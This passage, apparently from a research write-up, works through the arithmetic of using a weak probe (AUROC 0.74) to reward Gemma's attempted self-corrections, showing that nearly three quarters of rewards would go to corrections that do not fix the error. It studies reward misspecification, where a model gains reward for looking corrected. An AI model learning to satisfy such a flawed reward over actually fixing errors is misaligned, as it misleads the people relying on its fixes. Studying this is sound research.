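A weak probe would make this problem much worse. Only about 15% of the original Gemma's attempted corrections fixed the error, or roughly 5 in 32. Suppose a reward probe had an AUROC of 0.74, about what short-answer probes reach on LongFact. In the two-cloud model, a cut-off that accepts 70% of the good corrections also accepts 35% of the bad ones. Out of 32 attempts, the probe would reward about 3.5 good corrections and 9.5 bad ones, so nearly three quarters of the rewards would go to corrections that don't fix the error.
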